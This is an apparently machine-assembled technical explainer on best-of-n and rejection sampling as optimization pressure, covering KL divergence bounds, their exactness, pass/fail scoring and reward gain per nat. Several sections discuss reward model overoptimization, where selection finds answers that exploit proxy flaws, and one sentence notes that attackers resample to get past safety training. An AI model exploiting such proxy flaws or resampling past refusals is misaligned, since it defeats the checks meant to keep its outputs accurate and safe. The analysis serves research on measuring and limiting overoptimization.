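# Best-of-n and rejection sampling as measurable optimization pressure on a base distribution

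## What is best-of-n sampling, and in what sense does it apply optimization pressure?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better outputs from a generative model without changing the model. An operator draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores each one with a separate function, and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use the method to improve language models' answers. Researchers also use it to measure optimization pressure, because a short formula in n gives an upper bound on how far the selection can shift the distribution of outputs from the model's original one.

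The running example is a language model that answers questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations of complicated things. A second network, the reward model, takes in a question and a candidate answer and outputs one number. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built such a pair at OpenAI in *WebGPT*. Their language model was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web before it answered.

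### What imitation produces

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base distribution is the set of all answers the model could give to a prompt, each with its probability, before any selection. It depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. Nakano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8. At temperature zero, the model would give essentially the same answer every time, so a scorer would have nothing to choose between.

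The model learns these probabilities during pretraining by imitating text. Engineers adjust the network's weights to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this loss as the cross-entropy between the predicted distribution and the distribution in the corpus. According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the ideal solution is the frequency with which each token follows a given string in the data.

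Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss some question continue with a popular misconception and 30% with the correct explanation. A model that matches those shares has an average loss of 0.61 on that choice, while one that puts 99% on the correct explanation has an average loss of 3.23. Log-loss therefore trains the model to reproduce what people typically write, including their common mistakes. Nakano and colleagues call the resulting errors "imitative falsehoods", and they would remain even with unlimited data and computing power.

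Further training on hand-written examples has the same aim. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that this training pushes a model to put probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones, and that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Nakano and colleagues accordingly did not expect a model that only imitates its demonstrators to win more than half of its comparisons with them, but they allowed for an exception because the model might be less erratic than the people it copies.

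Selecting by score makes high-scoring answers more likely than they are in the base distribution. An answer's score rank is the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher. An ordinary sample falls in the top tenth of this ranking one time in ten, while the best of 16 samples falls there about 81% of the time (one minus 0.9 to the power 16).

Best-of-n can only select answers drawn from the base distribution, so it depends on what the model learned by imitation. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies this dependence in terms of coverage, which is roughly whether the trained model gives good responses enough probability to appear in a feasible number of draws. Low cross-entropy does not reliably indicate good coverage. On one task, the trained model had a large KL divergence (a measure of distance, defined below) from the data distribution, but its coverage was good and best-of-n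 succeeded.

### The procedure and its names

The score usually comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Labellers see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers train the reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two answers predicts the labellers' choice. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Nakano and colleagues trained their reward model on around 16,000 such comparisons.

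Best-of-n sampling draws n answers independently from the base distribution, scores each with the reward model, and returns the answer with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat the returned answer as a sample from a new distribution, which equals the base distribution at n = 1 and moves further from it as n increases.

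Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the reward scale without changing that order has no effect, as Stiennon and colleagues noted. The density ratio, which is an answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before, is never more than n. This is because an answer with base probability b must appear among the n draws to be selected, and the chance that it appears is at most n times b.

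The literature often calls best-of-n sampling "rejection sampling". Nakano and colleagues use that name, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms for it. The name is awkward because statisticians already used it for a different method, which samples from a complicated distribution by drawing from a simpler one and discarding draws that fail a test. The version relevant here is threshold rejection sampling, which draws answers until one meets a fixed criterion, such as a reward above 2, and returns that answer.

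Best-of-n draws exactly n samples and returns the highest-scoring one, even if all of them score poorly. Threshold rejection sampling keeps drawing until a sample meets a set criterion, so the number of draws varies. If 1% of the base distribution meets the criterion, this takes 100 draws on average.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "rejection sampling" also means a training method in which engineers generate completions, filter them with a reward model, and fine-tune the original model on the best ones. Unlike best-of-n alone, this method changes the model's weights. From here on, "best-of-n" means sampling with a fixed number of draws, and "threshold rejection sampling" means sampling with a fixed acceptance criterion.

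### Measuring the move in nats

To say how far selection has moved the model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new distribution from the base:

KL(new ‖ base) = the average, over answers y drawn from the new distribution, of log( new(y) / base(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

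Beirami and colleagues consider a model with only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2, and a reward model that scores the good one higher. Best-of-2 returns the bad answer only when both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time. The good answer's probability therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a ratio of 1.5 with a logarithm of 0.405, while the bad answer's falls from 1/2 to 1/4, a ratio of 0.5 with a logarithm of −0.693. Weighting these logarithms by the new probabilities gives the KL divergence from the base distribution, 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693, or 0.13 nats. With four draws, the bad answer is returned one time in sixteen and the divergence is 0.46 nats. As the number of draws grows, the divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats.

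That ceiling is the divergence from discarding the bad answer altogether, and the same calculation works for any set of answers. If we keep only the answers in a set with total base probability p, in their original proportions, the probability of every answer outside the set drops to zero. Each answer inside becomes 1/p times as likely as before, because the remaining probabilities must add up to one. The log ratio is therefore log(1/p) for every answer that can still occur, so the divergence, which is the average of that ratio, is exactly −log p.

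Keeping only the top half of the answers produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the base distribution. Keeping the top tenth produces 2.3, the top 1% 4.6 and the top 0.1% 6.9. Threshold rejection sampling has exactly this divergence, since it returns the first draw that lands in the top-scoring set. No procedure whose answers all fall in that set can have a smaller divergence, because any departure from the original proportions within the set adds to it. Best-of-n makes low-scoring answers rare but doesn't exclude them, and its divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for n = 64.

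OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, written by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao in 2022, uses this divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. In the earlier *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed judging an optimizer by the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved, with a smaller fraction meaning more optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the negative logarithm of this fraction, so reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as two bits, or 1.39 nats. KL divergence applies a similar idea to a whole distribution of outcomes.

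The −log p rule depends only on the probability of the set, not on what is in it. If 1% of the model's answers happen to mention Tuesday, keeping only those answers gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, the same as keeping the 1% with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a change unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence while improving nothing. The divergence measures how much a procedure has narrowed or shifted the distribution. In best-of-n, it measures optimization pressure towards a high score only because the score alone determines which answer survives.

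Best-of-n is useful for research mainly because the base model stays fixed, so every difference between the output at n = 1 and at n = 64 comes from selection. Researchers adjust only n, which requires no training run. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, updates the model's weights to raise the reward. Nakano and colleagues list its need for hyperparameter tuning among the possible reasons it did worse than best-of-n in their tests.

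Researchers can also measure best-of-n at many values of n using a single batch of samples. Nakano and colleagues draw one large batch of N answers, sort it by reward, and calculate how often each answer would score highest if one picked n of the N at random. With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-scoring answer scores highest in none of them, the next in one, the third in two and the top answer in three. Averaging an independent measure of quality, weighted by those shares, gives an unbiased estimate for best-of-2, and reweighting the same four answers gives one for best-of-3.

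Best-of-n sampling can't practically move far from the base distribution, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples, according to OpenAI's post.

### The proxy and the target

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in that is quick enough to compute thousands of times. The true reward is what the designer actually wants, for example that the answer be accurate and useful. The two can diverge, as described by Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Stiennon and colleagues found such a gap in their own reward models, which scored summaries of Reddit posts. They appended "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. Their smaller reward model scored the spoiled version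 higher about two times in three. A flaw like this does little harm while few candidates end with that question, but a search through hundreds of candidates will find the ones that do and promote them. Gao and colleagues use the term "overoptimization" for the harmful stage, in which the proxy reward continues to rise while the true reward stalls or falls.

### From summaries to inference-time scaling

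Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test scoring functions. If a score captures quality, the summaries that score highest among many samples should please human readers. They selected from up to 2,048 samples of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using three reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Selection by ROUGE reached its best result with fewer samples than selection by the reward models, but that result was considerably worse. A footnote in their paper gives the formula for the divergence.

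A year later, *WebGPT* made the method part of the finished system. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one its reward model ranked highest. People preferred these answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone should not be expected to raise the second figure above 50%. Raters also preferred the selected answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but the researchers considered this comparison weaker, partly because the raters had no references to check the facts against.

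OpenAI's 2022 post then explicitly used the method to study Goodhart's law, by plotting an estimate of the true reward against the divergence. Gao and colleagues extended the approach the same year. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human labelers and called its score the gold reward.

Best-of-n is now used for much more than question answering. Beirami and colleagues list several uses: Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n winners, other groups train models to imitate the selected distribution so that users need only one sample, and attackers sample repeatedly to get past a model's safety training. Another use is inference-time scaling, in which developers use more computation on each question instead of building a larger model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes best-of-n as a particularly popular way to do this. In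 its tests of a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the reward model was choosing among 512 answers.

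## Where does log n − (n−1)/n come from, and when is it exact?

Stiennon and colleagues gave the divergence of their best-of-n summaries as log n − (n−1)/n. The formula depends only on n, not on the language model, the prompt or the reward model, because its derivation replaces every answer with its score rank. It is exact if two independent draws never get the same score. Language models don't quite meet that condition because they sometimes write the same answer twice, so the true divergence is lower than the formula gives.

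### From scores to ranks

Suppose for now that two independent draws never tie in score. By definition, a tenth of the base distribution has a score rank u below 0.1, half has a rank below 0.5, and so on. The rank of a draw from the base distribution is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

Best-of-n draws n of these ranks and keeps the largest. The largest falls below a value t only if all n ranks do, which happens with probability tⁿ. The best of four, for instance, comes from the bottom half of the base distribution one time in sixteen. Differentiating tⁿ gives the density of the winner's rank:

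density at rank u = n·uⁿ⁻¹

The base density is 1 at every rank, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the best-of-n density to the base density for an answer with rank u. With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at rank 0.1 about 250 times less likely. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, give an example where the model's outputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward rises with the number. Each output is therefore its own rank, and best-of-n has exactly this density.

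The formula does not depend on the scale of the reward because, as *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) states in its appendix, best-of-n reweights answers by their rank and not by their raw score. For the same reason, the formula does not depend on how good the scorer is. An arbitrary score computed from the letters of an answer would produce the same divergence as an excellent reward model.

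The derivation requires the scorer to give an answer the same score every time. If the scorer adds fresh noise at each evaluation, some of the selection acts on the noise rather than the answers, and the divergence is smaller. If the scores are pure noise, the best of 64 is an ordinary sample and the divergence is zero.

### Averaging the logarithm

The KL divergence is the average of the log density ratio over the winners. Here that means integrating the logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ against n·uⁿ⁻¹ itself:

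KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du

The logarithm splits into log n, which is constant, and (n−1)·log u. This leaves only the winner's average value of log u to find. Integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du = [uⁿ·log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n

because the bracket is zero at both ends. Multiplying by n−1 and adding log n produces the formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The −1/n also has a more intuitive explanation. For an ordinary draw, −log u is exponentially distributed with mean 1, like the waiting time for a random event. The highest-ranked of n draws has the smallest −log u, and the shortest of n such waits averages 1/n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bases a proof on this conversion to exponential variables.

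The divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is less than log n because the best draw doesn't always land in the top 1/n of the distribution. The best of 64 draws, for example, lands in the top 1/64 only about 63% of the time. Otherwise it comes from further down, where the density ratio is smaller, and this brings the average log ratio below log n by (n−1)/n, or nearly one nat when n is large. Keeping exactly the top 1/n would give a divergence of log n, the natural first guess mentioned in OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law.

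| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 7.26 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 | 31.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 | 29,999 |

Going from n to 2n samples adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats. The first doubling, from one sample to two, adds 0.19, and the next adds 0.44. From 64 samples onward, each doubling adds about 0.69. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds about four nats.

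### Two other measures from the same density

KL divergence is an average, so bounding it only loosely constrains the probability of any single answer. The largest density ratio gives a stricter limit. Under best-of-n this ratio is n, reached at the top rank, so best-of-64 returns a one-in-a-million answer at most 64 times in a million. Another procedure with the same KL divergence, 3.17 nats, could return that answer about 27% of the time by moving probability to it from everything else.

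The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the base distribution, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. The average of the squared ratio is

∫₀¹ n²·u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n−1)

and subtracting 1 gives (n−1)²/(2n−1). For large n this is close to n/2. It grows so much faster than the KL divergence because squaring gives the top ranks, where the ratio approaches n, far more weight than a logarithm does.

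The chi-squared divergence is useful when researchers reweight ordinary samples to estimate what best-of-n would return. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* uses it to compute the effective share of the sample left after reweighting, 1/(1 + χ²), which equals (2n−1)/n² for best-of-n. This share is 75% at n = 2, 23% at n = 8 and 3.1% at n = 64. A thousand ordinary answers therefore carry about as much information about best-of-64 as 31 answers drawn from it directly.

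Mroueh derives several other divergences in the same way, including the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which averages over the base distribution instead of the best-of-n distribution. This swapped divergence is n − 1 − log n. At n = 64 it is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction. It is larger because best-of-64 makes low-ranking answers extremely rare, and an average over the base distribution includes all of them.

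### An upper bound, not an equality

In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound. They cite six works that state it as an equality. One of these is OpenAI's post, though Hilton and Gao call the formula exact there as long as the base distribution has no "point masses", meaning single outputs with a probability above zero. Every language model violates this condition, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many answers, and at least some of them must have positive probability.

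To find the exact distribution, Beirami and colleagues assume finitely many answers, each with a different score. Imagine the answers laid end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, with each one occupying a stretch as long as its base probability. Sampling from the model amounts to picking a point at random and returning the answer whose stretch contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and uses the one furthest to the right. An answer whose stretch runs from a to b therefore wins with probability

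bⁿ − aⁿ

This is the chance that all n points fall below b, minus the chance that they all fall below a.

One of their examples is a model with three possible answers, whose base probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-four returns the worst answer with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, the middle one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 64.8%, and the best one with the remaining 34.4%. The density ratios are 0.03, 1.08 and 3.44, all below the cap of 4. The divergence is 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

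The missing 0.19 nats come from shifts in the winning point that don't change the answer. The formula measures how far selection shifts the point along the line, including shifts within a single answer's stretch. When the middle answer wins, the point tends to lie towards the right-hand end of its stretch, but the output is the same wherever in the stretch it falls. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is a sum with one term for each answer. Each term is the answer's probability of winning, multiplied by the divergence between the distribution of the winning point within that answer's stretch and a uniform distribution. No term can be negative, so the true divergence never exceeds the formula. In the three-answer example, the middle answer, which covers 60% of the line, accounts for 0.18 of the 0.19 nats.

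Mroueh derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, the theorem that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. Turning a point on the line into an answer is such an operation, and it loses information whenever several points give the same answer. His proof also covers models with infinitely many outputs and cases where different outputs can have the same reward. He shows that the bound is exact if there are infinitely many outputs, each output has its own reward, and the distribution of rewards is continuous, without gaps or lumps.

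When the formula is wrong, it always overestimates the KL divergence, which makes older results easier to reinterpret. Graphs that plot reward or win rate against the formula place best-of-n too far to the right, so Beirami and colleagues describe the published trade-offs as conservative.

### How large the gap can get

For the model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence levels off at 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and grows without limit. The same thing eventually happens to any model with finitely many answers. If the single highest-scoring answer has base probability ε, it is almost certain to be among the draws once n is much larger than 1/ε. The output then hardly changes with n, and the divergence levels off at log(1/ε).

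The formula keeps growing as roughly log n − 1, so the gap grows like log(nε). If the best answer has base probability ε = 1%, the divergence can't exceed 4.61 nats, so at n = 1,000 the formula overstates it by at least 1.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues plot the true divergence for models that choose uniformly among 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 answers. It follows the formula at first and flattens when n is about equal to the number of answers. With less regular distributions, it can flatten and then start rising again. In one of their constructed examples, the best of five possible answers has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the second-best answer is soon selected nearly every time, and the divergence stays near log 4, or 1.39 nats, until n approaches 10,000. The rare best answer then begins to appear among the samples, and the divergence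 climbs towards 9.2 nats. Another example has three high-scoring answers with probabilities of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Its curve has a new step around each value of n at which the next of these answers starts to appear.

While n is small, the gap is small too. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most

2n(n−1) · (sum of the squared base probabilities of all answers)

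The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n draws, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs. The formula is therefore accurate when duplicates are very unlikely. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the sum of squares is at most δ, and the bound simplifies to 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 64 and δ equal to one in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats. For n = 1,000 and the same δ, the bound is about 2 nats, which is too loose to be of much use. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the same sum of squares to bound a related error in calculating how often the selected answer outscores an ordinary one.

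These bounds on the gap can be very pessimistic because they don't depend on where a common answer ranks, and a common answer matters to the gap only if it ranks near the top. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with the same stock refusal 40% of the time, and its other answers are all long and varied. If the reward model ranks the refusal last, the refusal wins a best-of-16 selection only when all sixteen draws are refusals, which happens less than once in a million attempts, so it adds almost nothing to the gap. If the reward model ranks the refusal first, the refusal wins almost every time, and the divergence is about log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, where the formula gives 1.84.

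### An estimator, and an unproved conjecture

The exact divergence can't practically be calculated for a real model, because that would require listing every possible answer with its score. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only one extra quantity, the base model's probability of the highest-scoring answer. This is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

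Their starting point is a tighter bound. They treat the highest-scoring answer as a single block of width ε and everything below it as perfectly fine-grained, which gives

d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−(1−ε)ⁿ) · log[(1−(1−ε)ⁿ)/ε]

The second half of d(ε) covers the top answer, which is selected with probability 1−(1−ε)ⁿ, and the first half covers all the other answers. When ε is the base probability of the true highest-scoring answer, d(ε) is provably at least as large as the actual divergence and no larger than log n − (n−1)/n.

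An operator rarely knows which of all possible answers would score highest, so the estimator uses the base probability of the answer that won instead. For the fair coin with four draws, both answers have probability 1/2, so the estimate is 0.50 nats whichever one wins. The true value is 0.46 nats, and the formula gives 0.64.

Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate, averaged over repeated runs, is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. Individual estimates can vary considerably. If a rare answer appears among the draws in only some runs, the winner's base probability may differ by orders of magnitude between runs, so the operator has to average several.

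They tested the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with a handful of prompts they describe as cherry-picked. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula is already loose at about 20 samples, while the estimate stays close to the tighter bound. One of the two rewards was the model's own log-likelihood, which gives the most probable answer the highest score and so makes ε as large as it can be for the prompt. The test therefore suits an estimator designed for large ε, and the formula would often be more accurate with a reward that favours less common answers.

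### Pass/fail scoring

Some scorers give only two scores, such as pass or fail for a program's tests, or right or wrong for the final answer to a school mathematics problem. Nearly all draws then tie with others, even if every text is different. Beirami and colleagues' gap bound and estimator both assume that different answers have different scores, so neither applies directly. The condition about point masses has to hold for the scores as well as the outputs.

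With ties, the result depends on how the procedure chooses among the top-scoring draws. The usual options are to pick one of them at random or to return the first one drawn, and both lead to the same distribution because the order of independent draws carries no information. Let F be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than a given answer, and F₋ the share that scores strictly lower. The answer's density ratio is then

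(Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ) / (F − F₋)

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* derives this for random choice among the tied draws. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, gives an equivalent expression for returning the first tied draw. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves that the ratio still lies between 0 and n, so the cap from the continuous case also applies here.

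If a fraction p of the base distribution passes, best-of-n returns a passing answer unless all n draws fail, so the pass rate rises from p to 1−(1−p)ⁿ. Selection multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, which is at most 1/p. The log ratio of selected to base probability is therefore at most log(1/p), and so is its average, the KL divergence. The values below are calculated from the exact probabilities.

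| n | Formula | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 20% | Pass rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 4.60 |
| Upper limit | none | 0.69 | 1.61 | 4.61 |

With pass-fail scoring, the formula overstates the divergence in two cases. When most answers pass or n is large, a passing answer is nearly certain, so additional samples change almost nothing. When passing answers are rare and n is small, usually none of the samples pass. At a 1% pass rate, all four draws fail 96% of the time, and best-of-4 then returns a typical wrong answer from the base distribution. The divergence is 0.03 nats, about one twenty-fifth of the formula's value.

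As n grows, pass/fail best-of-n turns into threshold rejection sampling, whose divergence is log(1/p). An operator can estimate this limit without knowing p. Beirami and colleagues show that if the first passing answer arrives on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals log(1/p) on average. The sum is 0 if the first draw passes and 2.08 if the first pass comes on the fifth draw. A single run gives a very rough estimate, but the average over many runs is unbiased.

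The limit of log(1/p) depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the rule is to always pick the shortest passing answer, for example, length becomes a second score and selection continues among the passing answers. The divergence can then exceed log(1/p), but stays below the value given by the general formula.

Coarse rating scales have the same effect as pass/fail scoring. If a judge gives whole-number grades and a fifth of the base distribution gets the top grade, the divergence can't exceed 1.61 nats, however long and varied the answers are. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* has a real example from SummEval, a benchmark with expert ratings of machine-written summaries. In a few rating sets, between 85% and 89% of the summaries share the top score, so selection can't produce more than about 0.16 nats. Best-of-2 would normally give 0.19 nats, but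 in these sets it gives less than 0.10, and the paper tests its forecasts only up to that limit. Of 2,101 combinations of n and rating set, only four fall within the limit, and all four involve such heavily tied scores.

### Long free-form answers

Neither source of error matters much when a typical reward model scores explanations several paragraphs long. Its scores have many decimal places, so different answers rarely tie, and text that long almost never appears twice.

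Suppose an answer is 200 tokens long and even the most likely answer has a probability of 50% at each token. Its total probability is 0.5 to the power 200, about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the gap bound is negligible at any practical n. A far more predictable model, whose most likely answer has a probability of 90% at each token, would still produce that answer less than once in a billion draws. The gap is then at most 0.000006 nats at n = 64 and 0.0014 at n = 1,000. At n = 60,000 the bound rises to about 5 nats, which is too large to be useful, although the actual gap may still be tiny.

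Lowering the sampling temperature makes the formula less accurate because it concentrates the base distribution on fewer answers. At temperature zero, the true divergence is essentially zero for every n, but the formula still gives log n − (n−1)/n.

The gap between the formula and the true divergence also depends on the prompt. At n = 64 the formula gives about 3.17 for every prompt, but the true divergence may be close to zero for a question with a one-word answer and very close to 3.17 for an essay request. Since the formula is an upper bound for each prompt, it is also an upper bound on the average over a mixed set of prompts, though the average can be far lower if the set contains many short factual questions.

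## How much reward does each unit of divergence buy?

Best-of-100 has a divergence of about 3.6 nats whichever reward model is used, but the gain in score depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 answers scores on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With other distributions, the gain can be under two standard deviations or over five. These gains are in the proxy reward, so they do not show whether the selected answers are more accurate or useful.

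### Why the upper tail matters

Let Q(u) be the score of an answer at rank u, so that Q(0.5) is the median score. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average score is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

For large n, this density puts nearly all its weight close to u = 1. The best of 100 samples comes from the top 5% of the base distribution 99.4% of the time, and from the bottom 80% about twice in ten billion attempts. The gain therefore depends on how far the scores in the top few percent extend above the average.

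The average proxy reward of the selected answer can't fall as n grows, because an extra draw either beats the current best or leaves it in place. Mroueh also proves that every quantile of the selected answer's reward is at least as high as the same quantile for a single draw from the base distribution. An operator therefore can't detect a decline in true quality by watching the average proxy reward.

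The table compares four score distributions. The gains are in standard deviations above the base average. In the power-law example, the share of answers that score above x is 1/x³.

| n | KL (nats) | √(2·KL) | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |

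Uniform scores have a maximum 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and best-of-10 achieves most of that gain on average. Normal scores have no maximum, but high scores become rare so quickly that the gain grows only about as fast as √(2·log n). With normal scores, going from one sample to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds 0.20.

If scores follow an exponential distribution, the share of answers above a given score shrinks by the same factor for every extra standard deviation. The best of n answers then has an average score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n standard deviations, which grows like log n. The divergence also grows like log n, so each further nat adds about one standard deviation to that average, however large n already is.

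Under the power law, the average winning score grows like the cube root of n, so taking ten times as many samples multiplies it by 2.15. At n = 10 the gain is barely larger than for normal scores, but at n = 1,000 it is more than four times as large. A tail like this may come from errors in the reward model, in which case the winners mostly have large errors.

### The square-root bound

Mroueh proves an upper limit on the gain for sub-Gaussian scores, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The exact condition is that, for every number λ, the logarithm of the average of exp(λ·(score − mean)) under the base distribution is at most λ²σ²/2. For normal scores, the two sides are equal and σ is the standard deviation.

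The proof starts from a general inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, that holds for any new distribution and any positive λ:

λ · gain ≤ KL + log( base average of exp(λ·(score − mean)) )

Replacing the last term with λ²σ²/2 and dividing by λ gives a gain of at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it becomes

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

For normal scores, best-of-n achieves 92% of this limit at n = 10, 93% at n = 100 and 94% at n = 1,000. This makes √KL a natural horizontal axis for plotting reward. The gain is then almost a straight line through the origin, and its slope rises only from 1.30 to 1.33 standard deviations per unit of √KL between n = 10 and n = 1,000. According to Mroueh, several groups, including Gao and colleagues, had already observed this kind of growth in the proxy reward.

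The bound also implies that raising the average reward by d standard deviations takes at least d²/2 nats of divergence. That minimum is 0.5 nats for the first standard deviation, another 1.5 for the second and another 2.5 for the third. The number of samples best-of-n needs grows even faster, from about 450 for a gain of three standard deviations to nearly 20,000 for a gain of four.

The derivation does not depend on how the new distribution was produced, so the limit applies to every method that changes the base distribution, including reinforcement learning. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed this limit. A larger gain per nat requires a base distribution with a wider or heavier upper tail of scores. For a class of somewhat heavier tails that includes the exponential, he derives a weaker bound, σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures how slowly the tail thins out. At large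 divergences the second term dominates, so the bound grows almost linearly with KL, which matches the linear growth in the table.

An upper bound does not guarantee that the gain keeps growing. Uniform scores satisfy the same condition, but their gain levels off at 1.73. Mroueh notes that if the upper tail is also at least as heavy as that of some normal distribution, the best-of-n gain grows at least as fast as a multiple of √(log n) once n is large enough.

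### The best possible exchange

The tilted distribution gives the highest average reward for a given divergence. Each answer's probability is

tilted(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward, β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z is the base average of exp(r/β), which makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β favours high rewards strongly, and a very large β leaves the base distribution almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on the divergence aims at this distribution.

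To see why it is optimal, subtract β times the divergence from the average reward. For any new distribution,

average reward − β·KL(new ‖ base) = β·log Z − β·KL(new ‖ tilted)

The first term on the right is the same for every new distribution. The second is zero if the new distribution is the tilted one and negative otherwise. Any other distribution with the same divergence from the base therefore has a lower average reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the optimum is unique for each divergence budget.

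Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while the tilted distribution also depends on their size. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The second answer is only slightly better than the first, but because it ranks higher, best-of-4 raises its probability from 20% to 50%. The third answer, which is far better, rises from 5% to 19%. A tilted distribution with the same divergence, 0.42 nats, leaves the second answer at about 19% and raises the third to 34%. Its average reward is 0.32, compared with 0.24 for best-of-4 and 0.09 for the base. In this example, plain best-of-n stays well short of the optimum until n is about 50, and the paper proposes a softer, randomized selection rule to close the gap.

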